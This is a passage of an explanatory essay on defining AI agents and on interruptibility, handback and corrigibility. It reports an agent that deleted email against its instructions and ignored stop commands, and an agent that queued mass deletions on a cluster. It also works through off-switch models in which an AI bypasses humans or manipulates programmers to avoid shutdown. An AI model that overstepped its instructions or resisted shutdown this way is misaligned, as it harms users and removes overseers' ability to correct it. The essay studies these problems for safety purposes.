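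Bent doesn't apply the checklist consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, older programs that answer questions from a fixed store of rules, partly because they can't learn. Yet learning isn't one of the three minimum requirements, and Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although it can't improve with experience either. This inconsistency doesn't invalidate the proposal, since expert systems could still fail for another reason, such as having no effect on their environment, but it shows how easily a graded property can become an unstated requirement.

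The requirements also involve matters of degree. Changes to the environment must be meaningful and persistent, but Bent gives no rule for how large or lasting they must be. Recommendation systems are one of Bent's borderline cases. Some track each user over time and pursue a clear objective, while many only match statistical patterns. Bent accepts that one system may count as an agent while another with a similar design does not.

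Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, also combine a checklist with a profile, but they set a different threshold. They define an autonomous AI agent as software in which a language model keeps a persistent state, makes multi-step plans, uses tools and can act without a person approving each step. The supervised coding assistant fails the last condition, at least until its programmer changes the settings. Robot vacuum cleaners also fall outside the definition, unless a language model controls them.

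Li and colleagues' profile has six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy and deployment. Several of these are categories with no natural order, so they can't be added up into a score. Running on a user's own computer, for instance, is no more or less agentic than running on a company's servers. They report that each of eight agent platforms had a different profile, but this is easy to achieve, since even two categories per axis would allow 64 profiles. More usefully, they found that none of the eight combines running locally with security good enough for a large company, a gap that a single score would not have revealed.

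### Does the word need a cut-off?

Suppose a contract requires a software supplier to keep a log of everything its "AI agents" do. The supplier can't tell from a profile of 2, 3, 4 and 2, or from a total of 11, whether a product needs a log. The contract could, for example, require one for any system that scores at least 3 on both autonomy and efficacy. The overnight coding assistant would then need a log and the supervised assistant wouldn't. This rule is still a threshold, but it is more explicit than the term "AI agents" alone.

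Laws also need a cut-off, because a duty either applies to a company or doesn't. Researchers can more easily do without one. Bent asks them to state which dimensions of agenticness they are studying and to what degree. A reader who knows this loses little if nobody settles whether the system counts as an agent.

The main argument against a threshold is that any cut-off is arbitrary. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Bent quotes, sees a grey zone between a model that is prompted once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps from high-level instructions, which clearly is. If a system needs consent for 20 of its 40 commands, it's hard to see why requiring consent for one more should change whether it is an agent.

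This is a good argument against a natural boundary, but a weaker one against drawing a line. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly different from driving at 50, but drivers and police still need a number, and some numbers are plainly worse than others. Using levels doesn't avoid arbitrary cut-offs either. A scale from 0 to 5 has five of them, so four such scales have 20, and the thermostat's autonomy score shows how uncertain it can be where a cut-off belongs.

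Some places to draw the line may also be less arbitrary than others. In Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, responsibility ratings seem to change abruptly at the point where the AI chose the means, rather than gradually. This is only a hint, because the experiment didn't isolate the AI's freedom, and judging who caused a loss is different from judging what counts as an agent.

The better objection to a threshold is that it can do harm if it measures the wrong thing. Osmond and Jego, who surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, warn of safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether a system causes harm. This is a reason to choose the property and the cut-off separately for each purpose. A rule about logs might depend on autonomy and efficacy, while a rule about testing might depend on generality, since a system that works in many fields can fail in more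 ways. Neither rule requires a general definition of an agent. The OECD's summary of its paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly recommends typologies based on autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

### One agent or several

The same summary separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent is a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. Inria (2026) likewise lists orchestrated collaboration between agents as a main characteristic of agentic AI.

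Other writers use the term for single systems. Shavit and colleagues define agentic AI systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. This definition does not require a second agent. Flehmig and colleagues follow them and give the example of one system that carries out a whole literature review.

Distinguishing single agents from groups of agents is useful because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, agents that interact can fail to coordinate, compete harmfully or collude, and testing each agent alone could miss all of this. But the OECD's description of agentic AI combines the number of agents with long duration, open-ended surroundings and little supervision, and these don't always go together. The overnight coding assistant works unsupervised for hours, yet it's a single agent. A pair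 of agents, one writing code and the other reviewing it, might finish in a minute and need consent for every step.

The number of agents can also depend on how someone describes the software. A coding assistant may start a second copy of its model, with fresh instructions, to search for a function. One developer could call the copy a second agent, while another could call it a tool, since the first model sends it a request and gets text back, as with any other tool. If "agentic AI" required several agents, the two developers could classify the same software differently.

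"Multi-agent system" is a clearer name for several coordinated agents because it doesn't imply anything about how long the agents run or who is watching them. Bent finds researchers discussing such systems as early as 1984.

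## Interruption and handback: what they are and how they work

The two overnight coding assistants both pursue goals, use tools and control the order of their steps, but only one has a working stop command. That one is interruptible, which means that a person can stop it while it is running. Handback means returning control of an unfinished task to a person, with enough information to continue it. A system can have one without the other. For example, cutting the power to a server interrupts whatever was running there without informing anyone how far the work had got.

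### Six operations

People use "stop" loosely for several operations that leave control in different hands:

| Operation | What happens | Who starts it | What remains | Who holds control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered stop | The run ends early | A person | Changes already made, but perhaps not the plan or the conversation | The person, ready or not |
| Pause | The run waits and can resume | A person, or a rule that the developer wrote in advance | Everything the run needs to resume | The person, until the run resumes |
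| Override | A person refuses or changes one action | A person | The whole run, plus the refusal or change | The system, from the next step |
| Self-started stop | The system ends or suspends its own run | The system | Varies by product | Whoever responds, if anyone does |
| Handback | A person takes over the unfinished task | The person or the system | The work so far and an account of it | The person |
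| Undo | Someone reverses past changes | The person or the system | The earlier state, ideally with a log | Whoever had it before |

An agent that stops to ask a question is usually pausing, not handing back control. If the overnight assistant needs a password and the programmer supplies it, the assistant carries on with the job. In a handback, the programmer would finish the repair. Feng and colleagues list as an open design question how an agent should respond when a user asks to take over.

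Stopping an agent prevents further changes but doesn't reverse the ones it has already made. Undoing those takes a new action, which can fail or come too late. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a second email asking a customer to ignore the first one doesn't unsend it.

### Having a stop, a stop that works, and a disposition to comply

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

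Yue couldn't stop the agent by sending a message from her phone, but going to the computer apparently worked. A message telling an agent to stop is more text for the model, so its effect depends on when the software delivers it and what the model does next. Ending the process doesn't depend on what the model does. Unix-like operating systems offer both kinds of stop. One signal lets a program save its work before ending, but the program can also ignore it. Another ends the program immediately, and the program can't block it.

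The incident doesn't show whether the model was disposed to comply. SmarterArticles suggests that the software dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but a model can produce that apology whatever caused the mistake.

Researchers use the word "corrigibility" for a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. The overnight assistant may well be corrigible, since its model isn't resisting anything, but it isn't interruptible because it has no working stop. A system can also be interruptible without being corrigible, as when a model disposed to evade shutdown runs on a server whose operator can cut the power. That system stays interruptible only as long as the model finds no way around the operator.

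Documentation can establish that a stop command exists, but someone has to test it under realistic conditions to find out whether it works. Yue's setup had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. If the law requires only that a stop button exist, a company could comply with one that fails under load.

### How an interrupt works in current agent software

Many software libraries for building agents include a pause for approval. Suppose the kettle shop's agent misreads the complaint and requests an $80 refund, although only one of the two kettles arrived cracked. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how its LangGraph library would handle this:

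1. Before paying anything, the refund step calls a function named `interrupt` and passes it the details that the employee needs to see.
2. The software saves the state of the run under an identifier and suspends the run. It will wait indefinitely.
3. An employee reviews the request, perhaps the next day, and can approve, reject or edit it. This employee changes $80 to $40.
4. The software finds the saved state by its identifier and passes the answer to the refund step, which pays $40. The run continues from there.

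The wait is a pause and the edit is an override. The employee never takes over the complaint, so there is no handback.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar procedure. Developers can also write a function that determines whether each call needs approval. The software can save the paused run to disk, and a different process can load it later.

Resuming can also cause errors. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, not from the line where it paused. If the refund step had logged "refund requested" before pausing, it would log it again on resuming. LangChain therefore advises developers to make lasting changes after the pause, or to use operations that give the same result when repeated. *Agent interrupts*, the guide to another such library, Genkit, describes two ways to resume. Either the person's answer becomes the tool's result, or the tool runs again with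 its original input. In the second case, Genkit rejects any change to that input to protect against forged requests.

The saved state also covers only the program. While the request waits overnight, another employee might refund the kettle by hand, so the refund tool has to check the order again before it pays. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with long-pending approvals because a developer may have changed the model or the tools in the meantime, but that marker doesn't record whether the customer already has the money.

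These functions pause a run only where a developer has provided for it, so they can't serve as a general stop button. Apache Burr's *Human in the Loop* describes an open-source library in which the developer lists the steps to halt before. The software always runs at least one step before checking the list. Stopping a run in the middle of a step requires another method.

### Safe stopping points

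Stopping an agent immediately can do harm. Suppose the overnight assistant is converting a shop's 10,000 prices from dollars to cents by multiplying each one by 100, and someone stops it after 6,000. The shop's old software, which reads prices as dollars, would charge $4,000 for a $40 kettle if its price had been converted, and new software that reads prices as cents would charge 40 cents if it hadn't. Running the conversion again from the start would multiply the first 6,000 prices a second time, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which prices those are, because 500 could be the price of a $500 sofa or a $5 mug.

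One remedy is a database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the whole conversion were one transaction, a stop after 6,000 products would leave every price in dollars. But a very large transaction can prevent the shop from updating its prices while it runs, so developers often split big migrations into batches.

A safer design adds a second column for prices in cents and leaves the dollar column alone. The assistant fills the new column in batches of 1,000 products, runs each batch as its own transaction, and records the last product it completed. If someone changes a price in the meantime, the new price has to go into both columns. The shop's software keeps reading the dollar column until the cents column is complete, and then a short final step switches it to the new column. Stopping after any batch is harmless because nothing reads the half-filled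 column yet.

A safe stopping point therefore needs four things:

- The software in use can still read the data correctly.
- There is a record of what the system has finished.
- The system has released any locks and has no requests outstanding.
- Someone can either continue the work or reverse it.

If an agent stops only at safe points, a person who interrupts it waits no longer than the longest gap between two of them. If there is a safe point after every batch and each batch takes two seconds, the wait is at most two seconds.

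Waiting for a safe point to stop is the wrong choice if the current step is doing the damage. If the assistant is deleting the wrong customers' records, finishing the batch deletes more of them. Operators therefore need two commands, one that stops the assistant at the next safe point and one that stops it immediately. Anyone who uses the immediate stop should expect to check the data afterwards.

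### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had chosen to share. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegated at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of the sessions that used it. A sub-agent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions, and it may go on editing files if a stop reaches only the first agent.

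Libraries differ in how they connect parent and child runs. In Apache Burr, a parent's list of halting points doesn't cover the steps of a child run, so the developer has to write code that passes the child's pause to the parent. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval request from a nested agent appears on the outer run, where the person is already looking. Both arrangements concern requests sent up from a child, whereas a stop has to reach every child run, including children of children.

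Scheduled jobs are harder to catch. The overnight assistant might add an entry to the server's scheduler to retry the price conversion at 3 a.m. The scheduler is a separate program, so it will start the job even if the assistant has stopped. If a programmer stops the assistant at 2 a.m., the job could still change the prices an hour later.

Queued commands raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. If the deletions had already reached the cluster, stopping the session might not have cancelled them.

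Stopping a run completely requires a list of every job it has started, stored outside the run. If the list might be incomplete, the operator can revoke the access keys that the jobs use. This also blocks unlisted jobs, though it may leave some of them half-finished. The operator can also let each job run only while a person or program keeps renewing its permission. If permission lasts ten minutes, every job loses it within ten minutes of its last renewal, even if the stop command never reaches the job.

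### Handing back control of a car

Engineers have had to define handback precisely for cars, because a moving car can't just stop in its lane until someone responds. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the standard that defines the six levels of driving automation, classifies systems by who drives and who performs the "fallback" when the system can't continue.

In SAE International's 2016 edition of *J3016*, a Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when it issues a "request to intervene". A Level 4 system performs this fallback itself. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 car driving itself through a motorway traffic jam comes to a crash scene it can't handle and issues a request, and the person steers around the crash. In another, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, so it switches on its hazard lights, parks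 at the side of the road and summons help. The standard calls this parked state a minimal risk condition.

The levels differ more in what they require of the person than in what the car can do. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision clarifies that a Level 3 system may perform some fallback automatically and that a Level 4 system may alert the people inside. At Level 3, though, someone still has a duty to respond. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry group, says this person need not watch the road but must always be available to resume driving. A Level 3 driver may therefore read a book but not fall asleep. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* adds that the driver must respond to certain vehicle failures.

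The overnight coding assistant has no such person. If it stops at 2 a.m. to ask about code that nobody is using yet, the job can wait until morning without harm, which is something like a minimal risk condition. If it stops halfway through overwriting the shop's prices, it is more like a car that has stopped steering. An agent that runs unattended therefore needs the Level 4 ability to reach a safe stopping point without help.

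### How long it takes a person to take over

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that drivers take an average of about 2.72 seconds to begin controlling the car after a request to take over. In its tests of two real cars in situations their systems couldn't handle, the warnings came only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left their lanes. A driver who relied on those warnings would have had to react about five times faster than average.

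Averages also understate how much warning people need. In the simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 participants took an average of 3.12 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 0.62. If those times followed a bell curve, a warning of 3.12 seconds would be too short for half the takeovers, and covering 97.5% of them would require about 4.3 seconds.

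*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no phone or other device in their hands, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Two of the researchers caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) that participants knew they were in an experiment, that collisions come from unusually slow takeovers, which an average hides, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

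Drivers can take back the wheel long before they understand the situation well enough to respond safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In another study it cites, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

Software usually allows more time, but people may also need much more. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when doing architecture or security work. These developers were returning to their own work, and taking over an agent's half-finished work is unlikely to be quicker. A system that asks for help but carries on if nobody answers within a minute hasn't really offered a handback,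 because a person would probably need longer than that to take over.

### Present but not informed

A person who takes over also needs to know the state of the task. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what an agent has to convey, including what it is doing, what it is about to do, what side effects it has had and whether it achieved the goal. For the price conversion, the agent would need to give more detail than "migration incomplete". A useful handback message would state that the new column holds prices for 6,000 of 10,000 products, name the last product completed, confirm that the shop still reads the dollar column, and mention the retry scheduled for 3 a.m.

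People may approve a dangerous action even when they have the information to recognize it. For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The decline over a session is still informative because those conditions were the same throughout.

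People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. If developers put those milestones at safe stopping points, people could stop the agent there without leaving its work in a broken state.

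People reviewing an agent's plans and judgement calls may simply defer to it, though. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent randomly set to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the agent just happened to share their views. Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake when several options are reasonable, but it means the analyst's approval added little independent judgement. Passi (2026) argues in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time, because long use of AI systems weakens the skills overseers need.

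### How often people interrupt and agents ask

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study measured interruptions in Claude Code per turn, the period from the user's message until the agent stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Automatic approval of every action also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

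That is plausible, but a longer turn also gives the user more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt led to about 5 actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts' sessions. Interrupting 5% of five-action turns means 1 interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of twelve-action turns means 0.75. This is only an illustration, because the two studies define experience differently, but interruptions per turn could rise while interruptions per action fall.

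On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than users interrupted. On Anthropic's public service, which other companies build on, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones.

Handback is rare, as the reasons for stopping show. When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Another 12% of stops were requests for passwords or other access. In all of these cases, the agent would continue once the user responded. Users interrupted to supply corrections or missing context in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In only 7% did they want to take the next step themselves, and in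 another 7% they had received enough help to proceed alone.

The data have several limits. They cover one company's models, and the Claude Code figures come mostly from software work, where people can test the results. Claude classified these data too, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The data don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments or whether users interrupted in time to prevent harm.

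Anthropic's finding that the agent stops itself more often than users stop it may not hold for other groups of users. In data from Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work after it had finished, or reported failures, in about 46% of turns. The sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results.

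Anthropic's February figures also predate a change in Claude Code. Since August 2026, new sessions on most non-enterprise plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

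## Whether stopping and handback belong in the definition

Of the definitions so far, only the one in OpenAI's practical guide mentions stopping. OpenAI writes that after a failure, an agent can "halt execution and transfer control back to the user". The agent starts this kind of stop itself, so an assistant can have this ability without obeying a user's stop commands, or obey them without having it. The sentence therefore supports including handback in the definition, but not the user's ability to interrupt the agent.

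OpenAI's list of characteristics may also describe a reliable agent rather than a minimal one, since OpenAI introduces them as what lets an agent act "reliably and consistently" for a user. Its one-line definition (a system that independently accomplishes tasks on someone's behalf) doesn't mention failure, and neither does its list of an agent's components, which are a model, tools and instructions. Later, the guide describes human intervention as a safeguard that developers add and that matters most early on. One trigger is a limit on failures, such as several unsuccessful attempts to understand what a customer wants. The other is a risky action, such as a large refund, which should go to a person until the developer has more confidence in the agent. A developer who gained this confidence and removed the second trigger would presumably still have an agent.

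A definition that required handback would have to specify how much information the person gets, because every agent loop returns control in a weak sense when it ends. An assistant that reaches its turn limit and leaves no account of a half-finished price conversion gives the programmer very little to continue from.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, treats interruptibility as one of seven practices for keeping agentic systems safe, not as one of its four dimensions of agenticness. The company that deploys an agent could have to ensure that the user can always stop it gracefully, either completely or from taking one kind of action, for instance by revoking its access to a bank account. In the paper's example, someone stops an agent arranging a five-person meeting after it has sent only two invitations. The agent could prepare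 for this by setting up a script that would warn the two invitees.

If stopping an agent is treated as a practice rather than as part of the definition, someone can be made responsible for it. Shavit and colleagues ask when interruptibility is the user's responsibility and when it is the developer's, and they suggest that a data centre might have to stop an agent if its user can't or won't. They also warn that people may lose the ability to shut systems down as those systems become more agentic. If the definition required agents to be stoppable, a system that people could no longer shut down would no longer count as an agent.

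The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* also makes interruptibility an operating principle and lists it separately from human oversight.

### The argument from agency law

One argument for a control condition borrows from the law, where "agent" has a settled meaning:

1. An agent acts on someone else's behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf, in the relevant sense, means being subject to that person's control.
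3. Control includes the power to give new instructions and to end the arrangement.
4. So a system that its user can't redirect or stop is not the user's agent.

The law supports the second and third premises. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, agency arises when two people agree that one will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The principal is the person whom the agent represents. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* calls this control essential. A principal can give new instructions and can end the agent's authority, even when that breaks a contract. DeMott illustrates the need for control with *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the backers of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The US Supreme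 Court held that the backers were not agents of the state, partly because neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case.

One problem with the analogy is that in law, an agent is a person. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, uses the word "person" for both the agent and the principal. A coding assistant therefore isn't a legal agent, however promptly it stops. Someone could borrow only the law's requirement of control, but would then have to explain why an AI agent must meet that requirement and not the others, such as consent and a duty of loyalty.

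The law also defines agency as a relationship, whereas most definitions of AI agents describe a kind of system. DeMott notes that philosophers use "agency" for a property of things that have purposes and desires. The textbook and research definitions are much closer to this sense. An engineer would call the same coding assistant an agent whether it ran for a programmer who could stop it or for a thief who had copied it.

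In law, control over an agent is mainly a right, and an agent who ignores it usually remains an agent. Suppose an employer phones a sales agent and tells her to stop, but she signs another contract anyway. She has broken her duty, but the contract may still bind the employer if the customer reasonably believed she had authority. The law still treats disobedient agents as agents so that someone is responsible for what they do. By analogy, an overnight AI assistant would still be an agent if its stop command failed.

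Requiring only that somebody has the *right* to stop the system would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every AI system has an owner with that right.

### Competence and incentives

Another argument for including stopping and handback is that pursuing a goal well sometimes requires them. A system has to notice when it is failing, and sometimes the sensible response is to stop and ask for help. An assistant that reruns the same broken command for hours barely seems to be pursuing a goal at all.

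This is a good reason to expect agents to notice failure, but an agent can notice a failure without returning control. When a test fails, the assistant can keep trying fixes all night and never hand the job to a person. A supporter can reply that users' goals come with unstated limits. A programmer who asks for a small repair doesn't want a $500 computing bill, so an assistant that carries on is failing at its actual task. That may well be true, but it makes the assistant a bad agent, which is still an agent. Similarly, a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a smoke alarm, and a landlord who has to provide a working one is at fault for leaving it like that.

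The remaining argument is that developers consult definitions when deciding what to build, and buyers use them to compare products. If everyone understood an agent to be something that can stop and hand back control, a product without those features would look unfinished. That expectation could influence products even where no law requires the features. The size of the effect is unclear, though, and a company could avoid the expectation by calling its product an "assistant" or a "workflow". A rule that covered these products regardless of name would be harder to avoid.

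### The system that nobody can stop

The main argument for leaving interruptibility out of the definition is that requiring it would exclude the most dangerous cases. Suppose a law requires companies to log everything their AI agents do and to report accidents, and the overnight assistant's stop command fails at 2 a.m. If an agent has to be interruptible, the assistant is no longer an agent after the failure, and the company doesn't have to log what it does next.

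If the definition of an agent included a working stop, nobody could break a law that required every agent to have one. A system without a working stop would not count as an agent, so the law wouldn't apply to it.

Supporters of inclusion could reply by changing the condition to "designed to be interruptible", so that the assistant with the broken command would still be an agent. But then the law would not apply to a developer who never built a way to stop the system, and that developer is probably the one it should cover.

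A better reply is to treat "agent" as a protected label. Many countries restrict which products shops can sell as butter, and a regulator could restrict "agent" to systems that people can stop. Buyers would then know that people could stop any system sold as an agent. But the regulator would still need a word for other systems that pursue goals with tools and little supervision, and most people already call those agents.

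### The off-switch game

Pursuing a goal might determine whether a system accepts being stopped. If every system with a goal had a reason to resist, requiring an agent to have a goal would conflict with requiring it to accept being stopped. If every such system had a reason to comply, the second requirement would be redundant.

The usual argument that an AI system would resist being switched off is that it couldn't achieve its goal afterward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot needs only the goal of fetching the coffee, not a survival instinct, to have this reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when the argument holds.

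In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know for certain what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

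- Act at once: `0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2`
- Switch itself off: `0`
- Wait for a human who never makes mistakes: `0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6`

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability `e`, waiting is worth

`0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e`

This is more than 0 if `e` is below 3/7, or about 43%. With a less reliable human, this robot would switch itself off, since acting at once is worth even less. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1. The robot waits only because the human's decision is evidence about whether the action is good.

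A more confident robot has more reason to bypass the human:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human errs with probability e | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

A robot that was certain the action was good would lose by waiting if the human might stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a slightly more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

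A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Making robots more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens their incentive to wait for a human's decision but makes them less useful.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

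### When the system knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may have a reason to avoid the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI system has a piece of code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only the system knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

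| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code the system has. On version 1.0, the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so the person agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

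The pair does better if the system runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, since that averages +1 and can't do much damage, and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The person then knows that a request means the code is for version 2.0, and agrees only if the computer runs 2.0. This policy averages +1.75. The system bypasses the person in half of all cases, even though both have the same goal and neither makes a mistake.

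The problem disappears if the system can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then make every decision. Handback messages are therefore more than a convenience. But Garber and colleagues also show that partial fixes, such as letting the system and the person exchange limited information or giving the person more information, can make the system wait less often.

These models undermine the claim that any system with a goal will resist being stopped. They show what is consistent with pursuing a goal, but they don't predict what a coding assistant will do, since a language model doesn't normally calculate expected values before deciding whether to obey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that human override hinders a system that treats its goal as settled but can benefit one that doesn't.

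### Corrigibility and its difficulties

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, doubted that uncertainty about its goal would be enough to make a system accept being switched off. They imagined a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers the details of its goal but not its programmers' mistake, which is in how they told it to find out what is good.

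"Corrigibility" asks for more than a system that stops. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. If a corrigible assistant running overnight noticed that its stop command had failed, it would therefore at least tell its programmers.

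One approach is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button, but it is hard to get the size of the reward right. Suppose that finishing a job is worth 10 to the system, that someone will press the button with probability 0.5, and that shutting down is then worth `c`. If the system leaves the button alone, it can expect

`0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c`

Now suppose it can talk its programmers out of pressing the button. This reduces the probability to 0.1, but takes time and lowers the value of the job to 9. The system can then expect

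`0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c`

which is better if `c` is below 7.75. For the same price, it could alarm the programmers and raise the probability to 0.9, which is worth `0.9 + 0.9c` and pays if `c` is above 10.25. So a small reward gives the system a reason to prevent its shutdown, and a large one gives it a reason to cause it, perhaps by doing something harmful.

Setting `c` at exactly 10, the value of the finished job, makes the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it then also gains nothing by repairing the button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. They also reject adding penalties for manipulation, because the system would still gain by finding a form of manipulation they didn't cover.

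Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), study the narrower problem of what a system learns from being stopped. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot could learn to disable its off button in the same way.

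They call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up choosing what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This can depend on a small detail of the learning method. One common method, Q-learning, values a step by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next. A forced shutdown doesn't change that estimate, so Q-learning can be safely interruptible. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so it counts the shutdown against going outside, though a simple change fixes this. The interruptions can't happen every time during learning, or the robot would never discover what the uninterrupted task is like.

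All of this assumes that the stop command works. Orseau and Armstrong assume the operator can always force the robot to stop and ask only how it behaves afterwards, so their result would not help with the assistant whose stop command is broken.

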